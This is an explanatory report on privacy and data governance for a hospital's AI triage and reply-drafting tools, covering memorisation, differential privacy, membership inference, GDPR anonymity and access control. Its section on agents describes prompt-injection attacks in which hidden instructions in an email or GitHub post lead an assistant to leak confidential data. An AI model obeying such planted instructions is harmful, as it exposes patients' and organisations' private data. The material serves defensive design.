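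Checksums can't detect poisoning that happened before the data arrived. The hospital could limit who may change labels, require a second person to approve bulk changes, and look for sudden shifts linked to a particular sender or staff member. It should also keep the nurses' test set away from the people who prepare the training data, so that one person can't corrupt both.

### How errors spread through a project

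Many organisations don't have complete records of this kind. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, held between April and December 2025. One joked that they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct a dataset's history. Version-control tools recorded what had changed but not why. Teams usually wrote datasheets afterwards, and these soon went out of date. In one organisation, the technical staff thought the legal team was reviewing procedures, while the legal team thought the technical staff were in charge of them.

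The sample was small, and most participants worked for large organisations. Wang and Groth also chose people with some experience of compliance, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of neglecting data. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, who worked in areas such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data sets off a series of harmful effects later in a project. They found that cascades had a prevalence of 92% and were often avoidable, but took time to appear.

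The figure comes from interviews, so it depends on what practitioners noticed and how they explained it. It does not measure the share of all AI projects that fail.

In the hospital, a cascade could start with a vague definition of "urgent". Clinics would apply it differently, the model would learn their inconsistencies, and it would score well on the test for repeating them. Staff might see so many false alarms that they stopped trusting the top of the queue and overlooked a real emergency there. By then, the definition would be several years old, and several teams would have worked on the system since it was written.

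### Audits of public datasets

Developers who use public datasets often can't rely on the documentation either. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) describes an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets widely used to train AI models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of datasets lacked adequate licence information, and half of the licences were miscategorised. A developer could therefore break a licence's terms without knowing it.

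Even a correct licence doesn't establish that using the data complies with data-protection law. If the hospital added a public collection of medical questions to its training data, the licence might allow copying, but it wouldn't show that the people who asked the questions knew about this use or that the hospital had a lawful basis for it.

Another audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), covered 14,000 web domains that supply text for AI training. Reuel reports that many sites had withdrawn permission, mostly through their terms of service or robots.txt files. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the share of text from the top sites with full robots.txt restrictions rose from 10% in 2017 to 23% in 2023 and 48% in 2024.

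Reuel's summary gives lower figures, with a rise from 5–7% to 20–33% in one year. These cover actively maintained sites in C4 rather than the top ones, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined.

These restrictions reflect the wishes of website owners, which may differ from those of the people whose information is on their pages. A forum's owner could let AI companies collect posts against members' wishes, or block them when members don't mind. A new restriction doesn't remove pages from copies that developers already have. Developers should therefore record when they collected each page and what the site allowed at the time.

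Neither audit measured how much personal data the collections contain. Outsiders can investigate that only if they have access to the data, and companies are disclosing less about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI developers disclose. Stanford HAI reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about training data.

### Whether anyone can check web-scale data

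A developer might object that all this works for 200,000 messages but not for billions of web pages. Nobody can read that much text, and the developer may not know what customers will use the model for.

Sampling partly answers the objection, because its precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. A random sample of 1,000 pages can estimate what share of a collection is spam, or is written in Spanish, to within about three percentage points, whether the collection has a million pages or ten billion.

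Checking a sample of pages works badly for rare content. If a sample of 1,000 pages contains no medical records, up to 0.3% of the pages in the whole collection still might, which would be three million pages in a collection of a billion. Software can search the whole collection for things with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but not for a story about a neighbour's illness in the same way. Developers can therefore estimate well how often common problems occur and remove some rare ones, but they can't promise that none are left.

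Random errors may cancel out in a large enough dataset, but systematic ones don't. Reuel describes a study of 14 models that connect images with text, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion images. The larger dataset made the models less likely to mistake people for animals, but it made the bigger models up to 69% more likely to classify Black and Latino men as criminals.

The final draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines the target population as the population a project is meant to draw conclusions about. A general-purpose model has no single target population, so nobody can tell whether its training data is representative until someone chooses a use. The developer can still document the data's sources, filters and known gaps, but a hospital using the model can better judge whether it suits its patients.

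Small datasets can go unchecked too. The best-known part of the heart dataset covers just 303 patients, yet the wrong names had been in use for at least 36 years when Pattabhi reported the reversal.

Article 10 doesn't specify how thoroughly a provider that fine-tunes someone else's model must examine the original training data. The hospital can't inspect that data, but it can test the model on the nurses' labelled messages before and after fine-tuning. If the original model already did worse on messages in a second language, at least part of the cause would lie outside the hospital's archive, and correcting the archive's labels might not be enough to fix the problem.

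## Limiting what a model retains about people, and testing it

A language model can retain parts of its training data word for word. The hospital's system could put one patient's phone number into a reply to another, even if its urgency labels were perfect. The hospital can lower this risk by training on fewer messages, removing repeated and identifying details, or using artificial messages. It can also train with differential privacy, which is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee but usually makes the model less accurate.

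### How a model comes to memorise

During training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Software compares each prediction with the real token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the real token more likely. Most of what a model learns this way is general. For example, it learns from thousands of messages that "throat" often follows "sore", and no single patient's messages make much difference to that.

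A phone number follows no general pattern, so a model can get better at predicting it only by retaining it. Researchers call this memorisation if someone can recover the number from the model.

Memorised details can start to appear in a model's output quite suddenly. Suppose a model generates a ten-digit number by picking each digit according to the probabilities it has learned. If every correct digit has a probability of 50%, the full number comes out about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% it comes out in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90% of them.

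*FictionalQA* (2025) describes repetition's role in causing memorisation as the most widely confirmed finding in memorisation research, and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly the same amount of memorisation.

### How many repetitions it takes

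In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned four small models, with one to two billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted secrets, each an email address or phone number. Each secret appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output.

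Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9% of the secrets it had been trained on five times and 88.1% of those repeated ten times. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% and 64.4%, respectively. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the secrets repeated up to ten times, 7.7% of those repeated 20 times, and 61.7% of those repeated 50 times.

To check whether some secrets were easier to memorise than others, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. The model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after 50.

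The hospital's training copy has four messages per patient on average, so a phone number at the end of each message would appear four times. Someone with a chronic illness might have written 40 messages. The patients who are ill most often would therefore face the highest risk, and they may also have the most information they want to keep private.

Noor and colleagues tested only small models and short secrets with a fixed format, so their thresholds may not hold for a story about someone's illness. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently increased the number of personal details researchers could extract from smaller models, but not from those with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The larger models still reproduced more details in total, some of them even without fine-tuning. Extraction rates also differed between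 the seven languages tested, so the hospital should test every language its patients write in.

The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model memorises. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that change a model's parameters with methods that work through its prompt, the text it receives as input. The prompt-based methods performed competitively and left less evidence of which texts the researchers had used. With these methods, memorisation also stayed low in larger models. The hospital could try a prompt-based method before it changes the model's parameters.

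### Leaving data out

A model can't retain messages it was never trained on. The hospital could drop appointment confirmations and signature lines, and use at most ten messages from each patient.

The hospital could also limit what each tool can output. A ranking tool that can only output one of three urgency levels can't reveal a phone number, though its output might still reveal whether a message was in its training data. The drafting tool is riskier because it writes free text. The hospital could train that tool on sample replies written by staff that contain no patient details.

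The drawback is that rare cases may disappear. If 2% of the 180,000 messages in the training copy are urgent, the model has only 3,600 urgent examples to learn from. A limit of ten messages per patient would remove the most text from chronically ill people, who may have written many of the urgent ones.

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates from training data takes little effort and works well to reduce memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same data with exact and near duplicates removed. According to *FictionalQA*, careful removal often improves a model's overall performance as well.

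The hospital's archive probably contains many duplicates, because email programs quote earlier messages in every reply. A patient's first description of her symptoms could appear six times in an exchange of six messages. Deleting the quoted text would remove these duplicates with almost no downside.

Removing duplicate messages wouldn't remove a phone number that appears at the end of 40 different messages. It could also delete too much. If 300 patients each wrote "chest pain since this morning", keeping only one of those messages would make a common emergency look rare.

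### Removing or replacing identifiers

Filtering software can remove the repeated phone number directly. If it finds 99% of phone numbers and misses the rest at random, there is a 33% chance that at least one of a patient's 40 copies stays in the data. The chance that five or more stay is only about 1 in 20,000, so an imperfect filter can still prevent most of the repetition. But the misses may not be random. If a patient always writes her number in an unusual way, the filter could miss all 40 copies.

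The training copy already has codes instead of names, and the hospital could replace phone numbers with codes too. Using the same code for a patient in every message preserves the history of her illness but also lets anyone with the data link her messages. Using a new code for each message prevents this but loses the history.

Neither option makes the archive anonymous. Removing every detail that could help identify someone would make the messages much less useful, because a patient's age, pregnancy or medication often determines how urgent her problem is.

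Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. As with the Council's proposal on pseudonymised data, this wouldn't help the cloud company, because it works on the hospital's behalf. For an independent research institute, whether the data is anonymous would depend on the institute's own means of identifying patients, including any help it could easily buy. A contract forbidding the institute to identify patients would support the case for anonymity but wouldn't be enough alone.

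### Using synthetic messages

Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates real data. If the hospital used software to generate 180,000 synthetic messages, engineers could train the model without handling the originals, and they could generate extra examples of rare emergencies.

A generator trained on the archive can memorise a real patient's story and repeat it in a supposedly invented message. The EDPB warns in its draft that synthetic data, like an AI model, may allow someone to infer new information about a particular person. A generator may also miss unusual cases, or get their medical details wrong. The hospital would have to test the generator for memorisation, and nurses would have to check a sample of its messages.

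### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. The idea is to compare two training runs, one with a particular record and one without it, and to require that their results be hard to tell apart. Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. Here Pr means probability. Epsilon (ε) sets how much more likely any result can become because of one record, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

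Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain message was or wasn't in the training data. Studying the model can multiply those even odds by at most e^ε. Leaving δ aside, the attacker's certainty can never rise above

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

That is 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8. An ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little against someone who starts at even odds.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital counts each message as a record, the epsilon for a patient with four messages can be up to four times as large.

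| Epsilon per message | Highest certainty about one message | Highest certainty about a patient with four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 99.97% | Practically 100% |

Treating all of a patient's messages as one record would make more sense. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends protecting whole users where it's clear which data belongs to whom, as it is in the hospital's archive. This requires more noise for the same epsilon, because a patient's messages together can influence the model more than a single message can.

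These limits describe the worst case, and real attackers usually learn much less. The limits also depend on what the attacker already believes. Someone who begins with a 1% suspicion can reach at most 2.7% when ε is 1, but 97% when ε is 8. Epsilon also adds up with each retraining, so if the hospital retrains on the same messages every three months with an ε of 1, the total could reach 4 in a year.

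The hospital should also choose a δ much smaller than 0.00001. A procedure that published each message outright with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition at that δ. For 180,000 messages, it would publish 1.8 of them on average.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that appear in many records. If a patient, her husband and her sister all wrote to the clinics about her illness, removing any one person's messages might change the model little, and it could still learn about the illness.

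### How private training works

Abadi and colleagues published the usual training method, DP-SGD, in 2016. It changes ordinary training in four steps:

1. Software calculates how each message on its own would change the model's parameters.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed limit, which engineers call clipping.
3. It adds up the changes for a batch of messages and mixes in random noise.
4. It keeps a running total of epsilon, and training stops before the total passes the chosen limit.

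Clipping stops an unusual message from having a large effect, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The hospital wouldn't have to write this software itself. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a free Google library that developers can use to fine-tune models privately.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while most users see only its outputs. A hospital that stores its model with a cloud company and gives users only the outputs might therefore lose accuracy to prevent an attack that few people could attempt. But the parameters could still leak, so the extra protection has some value.

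### What VaultGemma lost in accuracy

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, still seems to be the strongest language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 1 in 10 billion.

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) compares the VaultGemma model with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. The scores are percentages.

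| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary) | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA: everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now gives about the same performance as ordinary training did five years earlier. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design, so some of its gap to Gemma 3 may have nothing to do with privacy. The large loss on TriviaQA makes sense because private training makes any rare fact hard to learn, whether it is about a river or a patient. That loss should matter less for the hospital's drafting tool, which looks up the facts it needs in current records.

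To test memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50 tokens, exactly or closely. Every ordinary Gemma model did so at a detectable rate, though newer versions did so less often.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences, not people or documents. A document could appear up to seven times in the training data, which would raise the epsilon for its contents to as much as 14. Someone whose name appears on hundreds of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee.

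### Private fine-tuning

The experiment by Noor and colleagues is closer to the hospital's situation because it also fine-tuned existing models. They trained each model in three ways: normally, with clipping alone, and with full differential privacy at an epsilon of 5. The table shows the lowest tested number of repetitions at which a model reproduced at least half of the secrets. It also shows how well the models sorted news articles into four topics, the task most like sorting messages by urgency.

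| Model | Repetitions, normal training | Repetitions, clipping alone | Sorting accuracy, normal | Sorting accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Over 50 | Over 50 | 88.7% | 47.8% |

The researchers recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts after training with differential privacy. A quarter of those attempts targeted secrets that appeared only once, which they rarely recovered after normal training either. The 960 attempts on secrets repeated 50 times are much stronger evidence that differential privacy protects secrets.

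The guarantee doesn't explain the result for those secrets. For a secret repeated fifty times, an epsilon of 5 could add up to 250, which is too weak a guarantee to rule anything out. Private training worked far better here than the guarantee implies, but another model or a better attack might give a different result.

Clipping alone barely affected accuracy, but it did not reliably prevent leaks. It delayed them in LLaMA and Gemma-2, but Gemma-3 reproduced 83.3% of the secrets with 50 repetitions, compared with 61.7% after normal training.

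VaultGemma also shows that a privacy guarantee covers only one stage of training. Google trained it privately from the start, but after normal fine-tuning it reproduced 45.8% of the new secrets that were repeated 50 times. Likewise, if the hospital fine-tunes an ordinary model privately, this protects its patients but not the people in the supplier's original data.

Protecting privacy doesn't always reduce a model's performance. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), private fine-tuning made it harder to tell which texts a model had been trained on and improved its general use of language. However, the model fine-tuned without privacy protection was a weak baseline, because it had memorised its training data almost completely and did badly on other text. Stopping its training earlier might also have improved its performance.

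### Testing by extraction

An extraction test measures how much training data someone can get a model to reproduce. The tester either starts from real training texts, as Google did, or plants invented secrets in the training data, as Noor and colleagues did. Carlini and colleagues introduced the planted-secret method in 2019 and extracted training text from a large language model in 2021. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from models in commercial use.

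The hospital could plant 200 made-up phone numbers in its training copy, some once and others up to 40 times. If the model revealed none of them, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The test would also need several languages and several attempts per number, because a model that gives a harmless answer once may not do so every time.

### Testing by membership inference

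Membership inference measures whether a tester can tell that a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues described a membership inference attack on machine-learning models in 2017. The tester calculates a score for each record, often from how well the model predicts the record's text, and flags the highest-scoring records as members. If a model were trained on messages from patients at a clinic that treats only addiction, confirming that someone's message was in the training data would reveal that person's illness, even if the model never output any of the text.

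Suppose a tester tries this on 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members, and flags 5% of the members and 0.1% of the non-members.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 members | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| 50,000 non-members | 50 | 49,950 |

The test correctly classifies 52,450 of the 100,000 records, or 52%, which is barely better than chance. But 2,500 of the 2,550 records it flags as members are members, so its flags are correct 98% of the time. Reporting only the overall figure would hide a real privacy problem for those 2,500 people.

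The 98% figure depends on the share of members among the records tested. With 50,000 members among a million people, the same test would wrongly flag 950 non-members, and only 72% of its flags would be correct.

Differential privacy limits how much more often such a test can flag members than non-members. This one flags members 50 times as often, which is possible only if epsilon is at least 3.9, ignoring δ. With an epsilon of 1, a test that flagged 0.1% of non-members could flag at most 0.27% of members.

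Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports that one of the strongest known attacks worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. That is reassuring for the average record but is weak evidence about the most exposed ones. For example, the invented test above would have an AUC of only about 0.52 if it couldn't rank the records it doesn't flag.

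A good membership test may not predict which secrets will leak, either. One method that Noor and colleagues tried recognised members with an AUC above 0.96 in several models, but its scores predicted which planted secrets a model would reproduce with an AUC of 0.544. The hospital therefore needs both kinds of test, and it should report results for its most exposed patients as well as averages.

### When a model counts as anonymous

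If personal data remains in the fine-tuned model, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the archive. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected the idea that every AI model is automatically anonymous. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the data:

- someone extracting that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

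To judge whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, and what could happen if the model leaked. They may expect less testing of an internal model than of one anybody can download. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

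The words "every person" make this a hard test to pass. If an attack worked on one patient in 10,000, it would expose four or five of the 45,000 in the training copy. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 45,000, the hospital would need about 135,000 independent attempts without a single success. The EDPB also notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Regulators should therefore consider how the developer chose and prepared the data and whether it used differential privacy, along with the test results. A controller that can't document its measures may be in breach for that reason alone.

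The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation gives three criteria for data in general: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something meaningful about that person. One way to test the inference criterion is to compare what someone can infer about the person from a version made with their data and a version made without it. If the results are the same, the inference comes from general knowledge. Differential privacy makes a very similar comparison, though the draft sets no value for epsilon.

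A successful attack on a single person can be enough to fail, but only if the attacker can tell with reasonable confidence which result is right. The membership test that misses 95% of members would still be a problem under this rule, because 98% of its flags are correct. These details may change, since the draft was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

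### The view that models hold no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the opposite position five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, so merely storing a model isn't processing under the GDPR. On this view, training would still have to be lawful and people could still use their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but they would have no right to have anything erased from the model itself.

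Hamburg's argument has two parts. First, a model contains fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" rather than the name "Mia Müller", along with numbers that describe how often fragments occur together in different contexts. These numbers describe language in general, not a person. The Danish authority, which Hamburg cites, similarly compared a model to a statistical report. Second, extracting training data takes so much skill, time and money, and may be so clearly illegal, that it isn't a means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

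The first part of the argument would also apply to a text file, which consists of numbers that stand for letters, yet nobody would call a text file anonymous for that reason. In response to a related comparison with encryption, Hamburg says that no key can restore the whole training set from a model. That is true, but it doesn't help a patient whose phone number the model reveals. The EDPB accepts that a model's parameters differ from the original data but holds that they can still retain information about people.

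The second part of Hamburg's argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Hamburg argued that attackers need the original training data to confirm that a result is real, but anyone can check a phone number by calling it. In the tests by Noor and colleagues, the attacker needed only access to the model and the text that came before the secret. Some attackers might know that text, such as a former partner who knows how a patient's message began.

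Hamburg's position is stronger for models that have seen each personal detail once among trillions of words, since those details may be practically impossible to recover. Hamburg also acknowledges that people have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, and the hospital's model is fine-tuned. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that memorises personal data could itself be personal data, with legal consequences that its developers may not expect.

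The hospital would be wise to treat its model as personal data unless it has strong evidence that the model is anonymous. Treating it as personal data unnecessarily would mean protecting it more carefully than the law requires, but wrongly assuming it is anonymous could deny patients rights they have.

### Who loses accuracy

Private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. The hospital's training copy has about 3,384 urgent messages from patients who write in the main language and 216 from those who write in a second language. Random noise of the same size can easily hide what the model would have learned from the smaller group. Clipping adds to the problem because unusual messages tend to produce larger changes to the model, and the software shrinks those changes.

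Stanford HAI describes experiments by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) with models that classify faces. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four datasets but made the models less fair and less accurate, by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. None of the methods they tried improved privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability together. These results may not apply to models that handle messages, and the worst configuration isn't typical. But a study of Alzheimer's scans by Wasif and colleagues had similar results, and hospitals with less data suffered most.

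For the hospital, unfairness would mean missed emergencies. Patients who write in a second language send about 131 urgent messages a year. If the system found 95% of them after normal training and 80% after private training, it would miss 26 a year instead of 7. An average over all patients could hide most of this, because if the system still found 95% of everyone else's urgent messages, the overall rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

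Developers can reduce the damage. Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a smaller model and much larger batches than usual. They also found that relaxing epsilon helps little unless developers add data or computing power too. The hospital could collect more second-language messages, if it has a lawful basis.

The hospital doesn't have to make the same choice for both tools. If the ranking tool misses an emergency, a patient could die, and because it outputs only three urgency levels, it can't repeat anyone's words. The hospital could reasonably train it normally, on filtered messages, and restrict who can use it. The drafting tool can repeat what it has memorised, and a small loss of quality would do less harm because staff read its drafts before sending them. For that tool, the hospital should use differential privacy or leave patients' messages out of the training.

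## Controlling who and what can reach the data in use

A model that retained nothing about patients could still expose their data if it looked up the wrong record while drafting a reply. The third part of the Expert Group's requirement on privacy and data governance, which the European Commission summarises as "legitimised access to data", covers this risk. An organisation needs written rules on who may open personal data and under what conditions, and technical controls that enforce them. According to PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, only qualified staff who need the data should have access, and each should sign a confidentiality statement.

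### Roles, need to know and logs

*ARBITER* (2025), a paper on using AI to filter access, explains that organisations have traditionally relied on role-based access control, in which each user's role determines which data they may open. In the hospital, receptionists might see contact details and appointments, while doctors also see test results, medication and notes.

Access based on role alone can be too broad. If every doctor in the group can open all 50,000 patients' records, any of them can read about a neighbour. A need-to-know rule would also require a current reason, such as an appointment or a message assigned to that doctor. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, so the hospital could let doctors override it if they enter a reason and someone reviews the override afterwards.

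A log of who opened which record, when and why can deter a doctor from opening records out of curiosity if staff know that someone reads the log, but it can't block her access. The log should contain the record's number, not a copy of its contents.

The hospital should also keep its training, test and live data apart. The four engineers need the coded training copy and the two testers need the test set, but neither group needs patients' current records. Mistakes often happen while someone is investigating a problem. For example, an engineer looking into a bad draft may copy a live record into a test system with weaker controls. A set of invented patient records would make copying live ones unnecessary.

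### Why a fine-tuned model can't apply permissions

Fine-tuning mixes what a model learns from every message into the same parameters, and everyone who uses the model draws on all of them. Access to what the model learned from a particular message therefore can't be limited to certain people, as access to a folder can. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) write in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that this "flattens internal data silos". Since a model can memorise parts of its training data, it could give a receptionist text from messages she isn't allowed to open.

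Bhatt and colleagues, all at Microsoft, propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to open every document in its training data. They consider the alternatives too weak. A filter on the model's output can't detect whether an answer came from something this user isn't allowed to see. Differential privacy protects single records, but a confidential pay policy might be spread over hundreds of them.

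The rule forces a choice between more data and more users. Suppose the hospital's 180,000 training messages come from three clinics, staff can open only their own clinic's messages, and ten doctors work at all three.

| Training data | Messages | Staff who could use the model | Messages × staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 80,000 | 60 | 4.8 million |
| South clinic | 60,000 | 50 | 3 million |
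| East clinic | 40,000 | 40 | 1.6 million |
| All three | 180,000 | 10 | 1.8 million |

If nobody specifies who should get the model, the method looks for the combination with the largest product, which here is the North clinic. Finding the best combination is very slow in a large organisation, so the software starts from the documents' existing access lists. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning.

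For patient data, even the North model would break the rule. No receptionist there has a reason to open all 80,000 messages, so none of the 60 staff would qualify under a need-to-know policy. The hospital would do better to leave confidential material out of the drafting tool's training and keep it in a store that the tool searches while drafting. The rule seems too strict for the ranking tool, which can't repeat a patient's words.

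Some researchers are trying to build permissions into the model itself. *Permit* (2026) presents a way to apply them while a model generates text, but describes it as compatible with ordinary role-based access control, not a substitute for it.

### One message, two members of staff

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to a language model's prompt. Permissions can work normally because the documents are still separate.

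Suppose a patient writes, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? And are my blood results back?" A receptionist opens the message and asks for a draft reply.

1. The software checks that she has signed in as a receptionist and that the message is in her queue.
2. It searches the patient's record with her access rights.
3. The records system returns the appointment and the free slots. It withholds the blood results, so they never enter the prompt.
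4. The model drafts a reply that offers Monday at ten and says a doctor will answer about the results.
5. The log records the receptionist's name, the patient's number, the items returned and the time.

If a doctor opens the same message, the records system also returns the results, and the draft can explain that the patient's iron is low. The doctor and the receptionist use the same model, and it doesn't have to withhold anything from the receptionist.

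It would be a mistake for the hospital to instead give the AI system an account that can read everything and tell the model to hide test results from receptionists. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for such systems, concludes that checking access late in the process is far riskier than checking it early. Models are also unreliable at enforcing access rules. The one in *ARBITER* was 85% accurate, which at one decision per message would mean about 45 wrong decisions a day at the hospital. Some of these errors would block people who needed the data, and others would give access to people who shouldn't have it.

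Fixed checks depend on correct labels. If someone files a blood result as an appointment note, the receptionist's search will return it. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one group of defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of documents were mislabelled.

A tool can use a person's access rights only when someone is using the tool. The ranking tool runs before anyone has opened the message, so it should have access only to that message. The drafting tool should run only when a member of staff asks for a draft. A doctor's draft needs the same protection as the results it quotes, because saving it in a shared inbox would show those results to the receptionist.

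Access should also depend on who receives the reply. A doctor may be allowed to open the records of both a husband and a wife, but a reply to the husband shouldn't draw on his wife's record. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want every item checked against the rights of everyone involved in an exchange. If the husband's record links to his wife's, the software has to check again before following the link. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that makes this check at every step, and notes that such protections commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

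Permission checks cannot stop all inference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can work out sensitive facts from fragments that look harmless. A receptionist who sees a patient's weekly oncology appointments can guess the diagnosis without AI, but a model might include that guess in a message to the patient.

### Agents and hidden instructions

An agent that acts with a doctor's credentials can usually open and send anything the doctor can. Language models also receive instructions and ordinary text in the same form, so a sentence in an email or document can work as a command, and any incoming message could be an attack.

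In one scenario that Bhatt and colleagues studied, the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant look up confidential material and include it, disguised, in the reply. They report that this can work even when a person reviews both the email and the reply, so the hospital can't rely on staff approval to catch the attack.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. The security firm Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* describes how a single malicious post on the software site GitHub could lead an agent to send out private code, salary information and details of confidential projects. Consumer products carry related risks. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that Gemini may share data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely.

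If the agent can use the doctor's credentials to open 2,000 patients' records, one successful attack could expose them all. The software can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to the record of the patient who wrote the message, so that a patient who hides instructions in her message can reach only her own record.

Narrow permissions would prevent the agent from, for example, finding every patient who is overdue for a blood test. If it has to ask for permission constantly, staff will start approving requests without reading them. The hospital could keep access narrow by default and widen it for particular tasks for a limited time, during which the agent can't read outside messages or send anything. The agent should also have its own name in the log, so that people can tell later whether the doctor or her software opened a record.

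### Prompts, logs and memories

Using the system creates new personal data. At 300 messages a day, the hospital would collect about 55,000 prompts and drafts in six months. If it kept them all, they would outnumber the messages in its original archive in less than two years. They may also be more sensitive, because each prompt can combine a message with parts of the patient's record.

Some assistants also keep memories, which are notes from past conversations that they use in later ones. A detail about one patient could appear in a draft addressed to another, so the hospital should switch this feature off or tie each memory to a single patient.

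Copies of data can remain after the connection that produced them is removed. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access to the app's data but doesn't delete conversations that already used it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat also doesn't delete a file the user saved elsewhere in their account.

### What the main chatbot providers keep

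Staff may also paste patients' messages into their own chatbot accounts, where consumer terms apply. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Google's notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. All three companies make exceptions for legal and security reasons.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Stay until the user deletes them | User can delete them at any time | Deleted after 18 months by default; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
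| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it | Gone from storage within 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years |
| Training on chats | Depends on the user's settings | If the user allows it; de-identified data may stay for up to five years | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; may stay for up to 30 days | No training | No training; stay for 72 hours |

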